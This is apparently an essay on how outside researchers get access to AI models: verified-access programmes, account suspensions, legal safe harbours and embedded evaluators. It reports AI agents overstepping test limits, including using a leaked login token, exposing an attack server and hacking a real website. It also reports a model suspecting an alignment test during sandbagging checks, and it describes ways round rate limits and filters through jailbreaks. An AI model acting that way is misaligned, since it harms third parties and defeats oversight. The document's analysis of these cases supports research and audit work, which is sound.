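| OpenAI, early access (2024) | Selected safety researchers | None in the terms | OpenAI may review prompts and answers | Business terms apply, with extra bans | No appeal in the terms |
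| Anthropic, External Researcher Access | Safety and alignment researchers | Yes | Ordinary API rules | Appears to apply | General appeal form for bans |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | Any researcher outside the excluded countries | Up to $50,000 per project | Ordinary API rules, plus research interviews | Applies | Awards are final; general appeal form for bans |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted security professionals | Separate $10 million grant fund | Classifiers look for suspicious activity | Applies | No appeal in the announcement |
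| Anthropic, Cyber Verification | Individuals (lowest tier) and organisations | None; most users need a paid plan | Storage required by default, with human review of flags | Applies in full | New application after seven days |
| OpenAI, biology | Vetted organisations | None in the terms | OpenAI may ask for documents; customers report misuse within 24 hours | Approved uses only | OpenAI may suspend access at its discretion |

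The cyber programmes help people who use a model to test other software, but do much less for people who test the model itself. Anthropic adjusts only its cyber safeguards for members, so the auditor who rewords questions about dangerous advice would still meet the usual filters on subjects other than cybersecurity. Membership also does not by itself authorise jailbreaking Claude.

Members can contest individual mistakes, but this may be harder for holders of research credits. In an email to a member in September, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting a suspected false positive and promised that its staff would review the specific block. It also said that some work, such as developing ransomware, would stay blocked whatever the member's status. Such a review could be more useful to auditors than a general appeal, because it would begin before the account was in danger and would record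 which blocks were mistaken.

### When attackers use the researchers' entrance

Distillers have already exploited the access that providers set up for research. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes in response, but did not say how many fraudulent accounts it had found, so the share of research accounts that are fraudulent is unknown. Even so, the abuse is a reason not to exempt customers just because they have a university email address.

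A real researcher's account can also be used by someone else. NSA, CISA and FBI describe premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers, and resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. This explains some of the stranger conditions in the verified tiers. Anthropic counts seats in its upper tiers and removes members who serve customers without approval. In July 2026 OpenAI told individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to start using a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential stored on a physical device that nobody can copy remotely. This protects approved accounts from theft but doesn't stop applicants from lying to get approved. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that members who had not started using a passkey by September 1 would return to the default level of access.

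### Who the checks exclude

Each new check also turns away some honest researchers. OpenAI's credits require an affiliation, which excludes independent researchers and many journalists. Residents of China, Iran, Russia and several other countries cannot join AI for Science, whatever they study. Under the first October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic also weighs factors that have little to do with an applicant's honesty: the legal environment in which an organisation operates, the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

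Governments can narrow access much further. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline to comply. The Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI then restricted the release of its Sol model at the president's request. An identity check based on nationality would reject a foreign auditor with a flawless record but admit an American who intended to distill the model.

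Companies also choose among people who meet the formal criteria. Longpre and colleagues worried in 2024 that company-run access could favour researchers who share the company's values. When OpenAI opened a more permissive cyber model in April 2026, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. But the first users were vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, with wider access to follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Some selection is unavoidable while a company is checking applicants, but it becomes a problem for audits when a company chooses who tests its own product.

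Slow decisions have a similar effect. Klyman and colleagues, in their brief for HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, found that well-meaning researchers had to either wait for unresponsive access programmes or go ahead and risk their accounts. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is a clear improvement, but its two-week target for Red Team Access has slipped because of high demand.

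### Access that ends without warning

Researchers who get through all of this can still lose their access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In August 2026 researchers reported that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had revoked their limited access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI was in a security crisis at the time. Several of its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. OpenAI paused some training runs and prepared new ways of monitoring its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026).

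The timing suggests that OpenAI was reacting to what its models could do, though it had also announced tighter restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries the month before. Either way, a study that depended on the programme could have stopped halfway. The terms give researchers little protection against this. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend access without a refund whenever it judges this necessary for safety or its business. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw cyber access at its sole discretion, but ties this to activity that violates its policies.

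A provider needs to be able to cut off access quickly in an emergency. It could still tell the researchers why it did so, let them keep the data they have collected, and say when it will decide whether to restore their access. This would take the company little effort and would let an auditor report an interrupted study accurately.

### Fewer limits with the monitoring left on

Auditors sometimes need a provider to remove its filters so that they can test the model itself. Two incidents in July 2026, which OpenAI (2026) described in early August, show why someone should still monitor such tests.

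On July 25, UK AISI began a test in which AI agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve hidden text. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the models' underlying ability. It gave the agents real internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but did not tell them exactly how they could use that access. Agents went beyond the intended boundary in 19 cases, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 with another laboratory's models.

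Sol used a GitHub login token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside internet services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted it. UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour.

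The second incident happened at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for cyber risks. The test was supposed to have no internet connection, and the instructions told the models so, but somebody had misconfigured the environment. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model attacked the real site, found login details and used them. Irregular paused its evaluations and notified the people affected. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which a model hacked another organisation's system after an outside tester's configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

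All of these testers were genuine, so a better identity check would have made no difference. In the first incident, monitoring limited the damage because it did not depend on blocking particular prompts. UK AISI ran that monitoring itself, so this kind of supervision does not always require the provider to read an auditor's prompts.

OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also planned to set clearer expectations for isolation, monitoring, when to stop a test, and incident reporting. These plans concern agents that can act on other people's computers. An auditor who sends 30,000 questions and reads the replies cannot accidentally break into a website, so there is less reason to supervise the auditor closely. Monitoring would still show whether somebody had stolen the account or the traffic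 no longer matched the declared test.

For that auditor, a provider could raise the rate limit for an agreed period and switch off automatic suspension, but keep the query log. Any alarm would go to an employee who has the auditor's declaration and can question the auditor before closing the account. An auditor with secret test questions might still refuse to let the provider store its queries, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when Anthropic required this. In that case, the auditor could keep the log itself and agree to show it to the provider, or to someone both sides trust, if an alarm needs explaining.

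## Legal and technical safe harbours

A provider can close a researcher's account or sue the researcher, and it can do either without the other. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts, apparently without going to court. Another researcher might keep a working account throughout a study and hear from the company's lawyers only after publishing it.

A legal safe harbour commits a provider not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, and a technical safe harbour commits it not to suspend or restrict their accounts. If the auditor with 30,000 reworded questions had only legal protection, the provider could still cut off the test after 12,000. The auditor could send all 30,000 with only technical protection, but could then be afraid to publish the results because the provider might sue. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer both protections.

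### The laws behind the fear

Many of the leading AI companies are American, so researchers worry mainly about American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986 against hacking, allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Many violations are also crimes. An auditor logs in with a valid key, so a dispute would probably be about whether forbidden prompts exceed the access the company granted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read that part of the law narrowly, which makes it harder to treat merely breaking a service's rules as hacking. It is still unclear how courts would apply the law to jailbreaks.

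Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. Software can be copyrighted too, so a company might argue that its account checks or safety filters are such measures. Someone who breaks the rule wilfully and for profit can also face criminal charges.

A company can also rely on its contract with the customer. Anyone who opens an account accepts the terms of service, which usually include the usage policy, and the company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing.

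AI companies have seldom publicly used these laws against researchers. The closest case that Longpre and colleagues mention is a copyright suit by the New York Times, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself, so the allegation is weak evidence of how it would treat an academic. But security researchers in other fields have faced legal threats under the CFAA, and an academic without a legal department may not want to take that risk.

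The US Justice Department reduced one part of the risk in 2022 by announcing that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

This policy guides federal prosecutors, but companies can still sue. It also covers only security flaws, and an auditor who checks whether a model treats two groups of loan applicants differently may not be looking for one. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's wording helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".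 HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance.

### The Copyright Office's decision on AI research

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from section 1201 on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI to study bias and share their methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Academics and security organisations supported the petition and asked for a broader exemption covering research into whether AI is trustworthy.

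The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing a proposed exemption for outside research on AI models, mainly because section 1201 probably doesn't forbid such research. The Office considered only models that companies run on their own servers, tested without the company's permission. It examined three kinds of obstacle to this testing.

| Obstacle | How researchers get round it | Why this is probably not circumvention |
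|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Open a new account or use a colleague's | The login details are valid, and most district courts do not count their misuse as circumvention |
| Rate limit | Wait longer between requests, or change internet address | The limit requires users to hold back, not to supply a password or code |
| Filters and safety training | Write jailbreak prompts | A nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through anyway, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt |

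Waiting between requests is closer to obeying a rate limit than to evading it, and the Office noted that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. The legal status of changing internet addresses was less clear, because there was little evidence and the Office cited only one court decision on a similar practice. The Office also warned that hacking an authentication system could violate section 1201.

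The Office added that it did not endorse researchers opening new accounts after a ban. They may still be breaking their contract, and the company can close the new accounts too. In the Office's view, research suffers because companies control access to their own services, and an exemption from copyright law would not change that. In support, it cited Longpre and colleagues' own observation that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

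The petition's supporters did produce some evidence that access controls hinder research. *Masterkey* (2024), by Gelei Deng and colleagues, tested jailbreak prompts on popular chatbots but left Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, out of the main study because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspension. The team ran a smaller experiment on Ernie instead, and the rate limit restricted that too. This is one of the few documented cases in which these controls made a study smaller. The team reported no such trouble with chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The Office accepted that Baidu's controls had hindered the research, but found no sign that fear of section 1201 had.

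The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that the Office must consult, agreed with the Office about new accounts and rate limits. But it argued that some jailbreaks could count as circumvention, such as a prompt that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions it was trained not to disclose. Unlike the Office, NTIA therefore supported an exemption. It also gave weight to academics who said that section 1201 discouraged their research, while the Office dismissed these statements because they included no examples of abandoned research.

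The refusal is less of a setback for researchers than it sounds. The Office even worried that an exemption would wrongly imply that other research of this kind is illegal. But it based its reading on a limited record, and a court could disagree, especially about jailbreaks. Exemptions last for three years, so the next decision should come in 2027. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), supporters must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the conditions for an exemption are met. A documented example of a researcher abandoning a study specifically because of section 1201 would fill the largest gap in their 2024 case.

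### What the 2024 proposal asks of each side

Longpre and colleagues drafted a legal safe harbour in which each clause addresses one of the legal risks. Under it, the company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy.

| Risk to the researcher | The company's promise | What the promise cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Treats the research as authorised, also under similar state laws | Stop a prosecutor |
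| Section 1201 | Makes no claim for getting round technical protections | Stop a prosecutor |
| Terms of use and usage policy | Waives any rule that forbids the research, for that purpose only | Keep the account open |
| A lawsuit by somebody else | Makes it known that the research was in good faith | Stop the lawsuit |

The protection would cover research into any flaw, including outputs that the usage policy forbids, but it would not cover crimes. In some places it is illegal to make a model produce certain images, whatever the reason, and a company cannot give permission for that.

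In return, researchers would accept duties taken mostly from the rules for security testing. They would have to test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law. They could not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy. If they came across someone else's data, they would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

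These duties suit a person who finds one hole in a website better than an auditor who is counting how often a model gives dangerous answers. If the auditor sees the first dangerous answer at question 3,000 and reports it promptly, the company might fix the fault before question 30,000, and the final count would mix two versions of the model. The two sides could agree that the auditor reports urgent failures immediately and ordinary ones at the end of the run.

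Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith. If it were, it could withdraw the protection from a critic whose findings were embarrassing.

The technical safe harbour is worded more weakly. The company promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, whereas it rules out legal action entirely. It also promises

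- not to limit research because the results may be against its interests
- to run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review
- to offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse
- to reinstate researchers whom it has wrongly penalised.

### Keys from a university

Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, nonprofits and government bodies, rather than the provider, choose which researchers get access. Each organisation would receive its own API keys to give to the researchers it selects. The provider could trace all traffic to the organisation, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already has a similar role in social media research, as the intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

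Delegated keys would save the provider from reviewing thousands of applications, and researchers would no longer have to ask permission from the company they want to criticise. This could still fail if the company accepted only a few friendly partners. Longpre and colleagues therefore want the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers, to help choose the partners. They also name nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons as possible partners, which might help researchers without a university post.

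Responsibility for misuse could make the partners cautious too. If a provider can revoke a whole university's keys over one student's jailbreaks, the university may refuse the same projects that a company would. Giving each project its own key would reduce this risk, because the provider could suspend one project without interrupting the others.

Companies that don't want to share control could instead improve their own decisions, by publishing their criteria, answering within a fixed time and giving reasons. In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues sketch a procedure that combines registration beforehand with review after a suspension:

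1. The researcher files a form with the API key, institution, team members, dates, research topic and the forbidden subjects that the prompts will cover.
2. If the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a form. If there is none, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is a form, they check whether the institution is recognised, whether the violations match the declared topics and dates, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
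4. If they are still concerned, they can suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's organisation or supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, within a fixed period such as 30 days.

### A suspended auditor and a false one

Suppose a provider's software flags an auditor after 12,000 of a study's 30,000 questions. If the auditor registered the study, an employee can compare the questions with the registration form and may never need to close the account. Otherwise, the provider can suspend the account at once, and an appeal could take a month.

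A successful appeal would restore the account but might not save the study, because the provider could update the model or its filters during that month. The proposal does not require the provider to keep the old version available, so the auditor might have to start again or publish results from the 12,000 answers already collected. A legal safe harbour would let the auditor publish those results safely, but they would support a weaker claim. If none of the answers was a failure, the auditor could claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 4,000, instead of one in 10,000.

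Suppose that the flagged account belongs to a distiller who claims to be doing research. If the distiller has no form, the provider suspends the account, as before. A form would require the backing of a recognised institution, which would exclude most fraudulent accounts but not someone using a stolen key or a dishonest member of a real university. In those cases even a quick review could be too slow, because an account at the output limit of Anthropic's Start tier can collect about 480,000 answers of 300 tokens each in one more day.

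The provider should therefore be able to pause a flagged account while it checks the form. A one-day pause would do a registered auditor little harm and leave a distiller with only the answers collected so far. A thirty-day pause would harm the auditor far more without stopping the distiller any sooner.

Longpre and colleagues argue that their safe harbours would not help attackers, because the safe harbours protect researchers only if a later review finds that they obeyed the law and the disclosure rules. They draw on a proposal by Abdo and colleagues (2022) for research on social media, which based protection on how people use their access rather than who they are.

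A company that promised not to sue good-faith researchers could still sue a distiller, because a court considers conduct after the fact and the distiller would have a rival model to show but no reported flaws. The promise would also do little to weaken deterrence against people like those behind the 24,000 fraudulent Anthropic accounts, who used false identities and were probably not worried about American courts.

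The argument is much weaker for suspensions, because no later ruling can take back the answers an account has already received. How much this matters depends on the subject. Somebody who lies about auditing a model for hiring bias gets some answers about job applications, but if somebody lies about testing a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, a single answer could contribute to a disaster. It would make sense to offer the technical safe harbour widely for low-risk subjects and require advance checks for the most dangerous ones. Longpre and colleagues accept that some exemptions may need advance review.

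### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Both companies invite outsiders to report flaws, but they wrote their protections mainly for people who test computer systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities in its websites, applications and other systems. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, but the policy does not address account suspensions. It also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", so it does not cover the auditor's work. Anthropic still asks people to email it about jailbreaks, but does not promise to protect those who find them.

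Several of the policy's rules would also be awkward for an auditor if the policy covered model testing. Researchers must avoid tools that generate a lot of traffic, which could rule out 30,000 scripted queries. They must not keep the data they collect, but others need an auditor's transcripts to check the results. They may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to show it exists, so an auditor would have to stop at the first failure and could not measure how often it occurs.

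The policy also leaves Anthropic alone to judge good faith, an arrangement Longpre and colleagues had complained about a year earlier. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith in those who follow the rules, and that flaws reported before a policy change will stay under the old version. These assurances are useful, but the policy gives researchers who disagree with Anthropic's judgement nobody else to appeal to.

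Anthropic repeats its promise not to sue in the terms of its public bug bounty, dated May 7, 2026, but reserves the final decision on whether a researcher acted in good faith. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by Anthropic's models. Anthropic's separate programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks, on HackerOne, covers only cybersecurity, so auditors of other dangers still have to rely on getting prior authorisation or writing to an email address.

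OpenAI went further in January 2024, when it extended its legal safe harbour to "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the seven companies had come to full legal protection, though they found its scope unclear. Researchers still risked having their accounts suspended.

OpenAI's policy for cataloguing security flaws now excludes jailbreaks, false statements and ways around its content rules. OpenAI asks people to report these through other channels, including its Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI says the bounty does not cover general jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information, but it might cover a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

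Under the same programme, OpenAI pays for reports of how users can evade suspensions, manipulate the signals that make an account look trustworthy, or bypass controls on automated use. It also accepts outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning. Someone who shows how a distiller could get round a ban may therefore earn a reward. An auditor who sends 30,000 questions and finds no failures has nothing to submit, because bounties reward the discovery of flaws, even though a low failure rate is a useful result.

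### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard legal safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers who face claims from third parties. These commitments closely resemble the legal half of the 2024 proposal. HackerOne says the framework also follows later recommendations, including those in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), which proposes better ways for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI.

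The framework covers research into a model's behaviour, unwanted outputs and ways round its safeguards, which older policies often exclude. According to HackerOne's guidance, the company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to established best practice, and the company may not withdraw protection afterwards because of the disagreement. This addresses the main complaint about sole discretion, although the guidance does not appoint an independent person to settle the dispute.

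The framework applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A shop that uses Claude to answer customers could authorise tests of its own service, but could not waive Anthropic's rules. Adoption also does not change the scope of the organisation's reporting programme, so researchers have to check that it includes the model they want to test. The commitments do not require an adopter to keep an account open or restore a suspended one. An exemption from the terms removes one reason to close an account, but an automatic system could still flag the researcher's traffic.

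It is unclear how many organisations have adopted the safe harbour. Adopters can display a badge on their HackerOne page, but neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report names any. The announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and others as customers, but not as adopters. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bug bounty from May 2026, the field for AI protection is empty, so Anthropic had apparently not adopted the safe harbour by then. The programme that this bounty replaced had HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research, according to a record of the closed programme (Anthropic, 2026).

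HackerOne's older safe harbour, introduced in 2022, gives a rough idea of how slowly such promises spread. HackerOne now turns it on by default for new programmes, but pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 of the 590 programmes visible to an ordinary researcher's account, or 29%. The AI version is probably less common because organisations have to opt in, but pwnkit did not count it.

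The same audit suggests that rules against automated testing could hinder auditors even where the law does not. It found that 131 programmes banned automated testing, another 198 discouraged or restricted it, and only two explicitly allowed it. The rest did not mention it. pwnkit has an interest in the subject because it makes an automated testing tool, and it sorted the policies by searching for key phrases. Most of these programmes also concern websites and other software, where heavy traffic can disrupt a service. An API for a language model already has a rate limit to prevent that, so a company that adopts the AI safe harbour could safely allow scripts that stay within the limit.

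### Beyond voluntary promises

The European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing is voluntary. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they show that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies or are unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

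This commitment makes outside testing a normal part of releasing a model. But it applies to evaluators the company appoints, so it does not by itself help an academic or journalist who wants to test a model uninvited.

In the United States, supporters of safe harbours have appealed to lawmakers as well as companies. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out that Congress encourages bug bounties and legal protection for security research, but has not done the same for AI safety research. In a later brief, Klyman and colleagues urge policymakers to make a safe harbour for good-faith research a top priority.

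Legislation could give researchers a right that lasts for the whole of a study, whereas a company can rewrite its policy at any time. It could also protect them from prosecution, which a company has no power to prevent. The Justice Department could reduce the risk of prosecution by extending its 2022 policy to research on bias, dangerous advice and other failures that are not security flaws. However, the department can change its policy too, and Longpre and colleagues conclude that a guarantee against criminal charges may require a statute.

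## Evaluators inside the company and anonymous testers outside it

An auditor who registers a study with the provider reveals that a test is coming. The provider then knows which account to watch, on which dates and for what subject. If it stores queries, it also has the test questions.

### What a provider can do once it recognises an auditor

The simplest misuse of an auditor's questions is to train on them. Say a model gives dangerous advice on 2% of all questions about some subject, and an auditor sends the same 1,000 questions every quarter. The first audit finds about 20 failures. If the provider corrects only those 20 answers, the next audit finds none, but customers who ask other questions still get dangerous advice almost as often as before. This could also happen by accident, because logged questions can end up in training data. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third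 party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, since a model's score may overstate its ability if it has already been exposed to a task. But new questions are expensive to write, and a provider that logs them can train on them after one use. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories should not store or analyse their external evaluators' test runs without permission, but this doesn't help an auditor who tests a model uninvited.

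A provider could also serve a more cautious model to the auditor's account. This would take little extra engineering, because an API already looks up each account's limits and safeguards, and Anthropic's API can pass a request to another model.

Nobody seems to have published a case of an AI company secretly doing this to an auditor. The closest case involved Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download. Meta had labelled it experimental, but the ranking's operators said the company should have made the difference clearer.

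A clearer precedent comes from outside AI. In 2017 the New York Times reported that the ride-hailing company Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify city officials who were trying to catch its drivers. Uber recognised the officials partly by their payment cards, and its app then showed them cars that did not exist. AI companies hold similar account data and may also dislike what an inspector finds, which is a reason for precautions but not evidence of fraud.

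The model itself may also recognise a test. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. An anonymous account would not solve this problem, because the model can recognise the test from the prompts.

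### Answers that commit the company

Once a company has answered an auditor's questions, any model it later claims to run has to give the same answers. Yan and Zhang (2022) used this idea in *Active Fairness Auditing* to design what they call a manipulation-proof audit. They assume the auditor knows what family of models the company chooses from. The auditor keeps asking questions until all the models in the family that fit the answers have nearly the same gap in approval rates between two groups. The company can still swap its model afterwards, but a model with a noticeably different gap would contradict an earlier answer.

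A hypothetical lender scores applicants from 1 to 100 and approves everyone at or above a secret threshold. It has 50 male and 50 female applicants. The auditor asks about a score of 50, which the lender rejects, and a score of 75, which it approves, so the threshold must be between 51 and 75. Twenty men and ten women score 75 or more, and another five men and ten women score between 51 and 74. Whichever threshold in that range the lender later claims, it must approve 20 to 25 men and 10 to 20 women. The men's approval rate is therefore between 0 and 30 percentage points higher than the women's. With five more well-chosen questions, the auditor can find the exact threshold, and the lender can then no longer change the gap by claiming a different threshold.

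In general, the auditor can guarantee the gap to within *ε* once

largest gap among the remaining models − smallest gap among them ≤ 2*ε*

The method works here because a threshold rule is rigid. If the lender uses a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, each answer shows only how the model treats that applicant. Suppose the auditor asks about ten men and ten women, and the lender approves five of each. The other 80 answers could be anything, so the lender could approve anywhere from 5 to 45 of the 50 men and from 5 to 45 of the 50 women. The gap in approval rates could be as large as 80 points in either direction. To estimate it to within two points, the auditor would have to ask about 98 of the 100 applicants.

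Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this limit in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* If a company's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions does better than picking them at random. In their experiments with common types of model, manipulation was harder to rule out when the models were more flexible.

Language models are extremely flexible, and they can receive vastly more prompts than there are applicants in the example. An auditor's 30,000 answers therefore put almost no limit on how the model may treat other prompts. A detector such as IRIS may reveal a different model. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, access to internal activity helped reveal swapped answers. Otherwise, the auditor has to ask the same questions from an account the company doesn't recognise, or get permission to look inside.

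### What evaluators can see from inside

Embedded evaluators work within the company with access that ordinary customers lack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough. Until recently, outsiders often got access shortly before the public release. According to Apollo, a test at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on procedures, for example whether the company monitors every copy of a model it runs.

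No number of API queries to a released model would answer these questions. Access to training material can also help evaluators examine the model itself. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the model's parameters and training data found it, while the team with only API access did not.

However, evaluators working inside a company may still have little access. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

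Anthropic went furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October 2026 it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and compared them to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

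METR had less control over publication in an earlier exercise. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and could then disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

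Outside evaluators have published findings that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. In November METR released an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, something customers could not have measured through the company's API. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own.

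### OpenAI's four agreements

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked outside assessors in September to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check the evidence and whether staff had kept to the stated conditions. OpenAI also wanted its safeguards tested under realistic conditions. Companies under review would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

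OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, 2026, with agreements covering four organisations. The table combines the assessors' descriptions with the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access announced |
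|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and some OpenAI researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward, including failures its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
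| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

The projects are short. Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Transluce gets six weeks, starting in early December, and a more complete assessment with broader access is planned for early 2027. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

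All four have agreed to some limits on what they publish. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

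Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. It pays for computing power and equipment, but not for the assessment itself. Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions, and will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

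Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception only in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it, but the public would not. This is a major restriction because testing unreleased models is one of the main advantages of embedding.

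OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" on September 12. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news about a colleague's project would probably hesitate to approach them.

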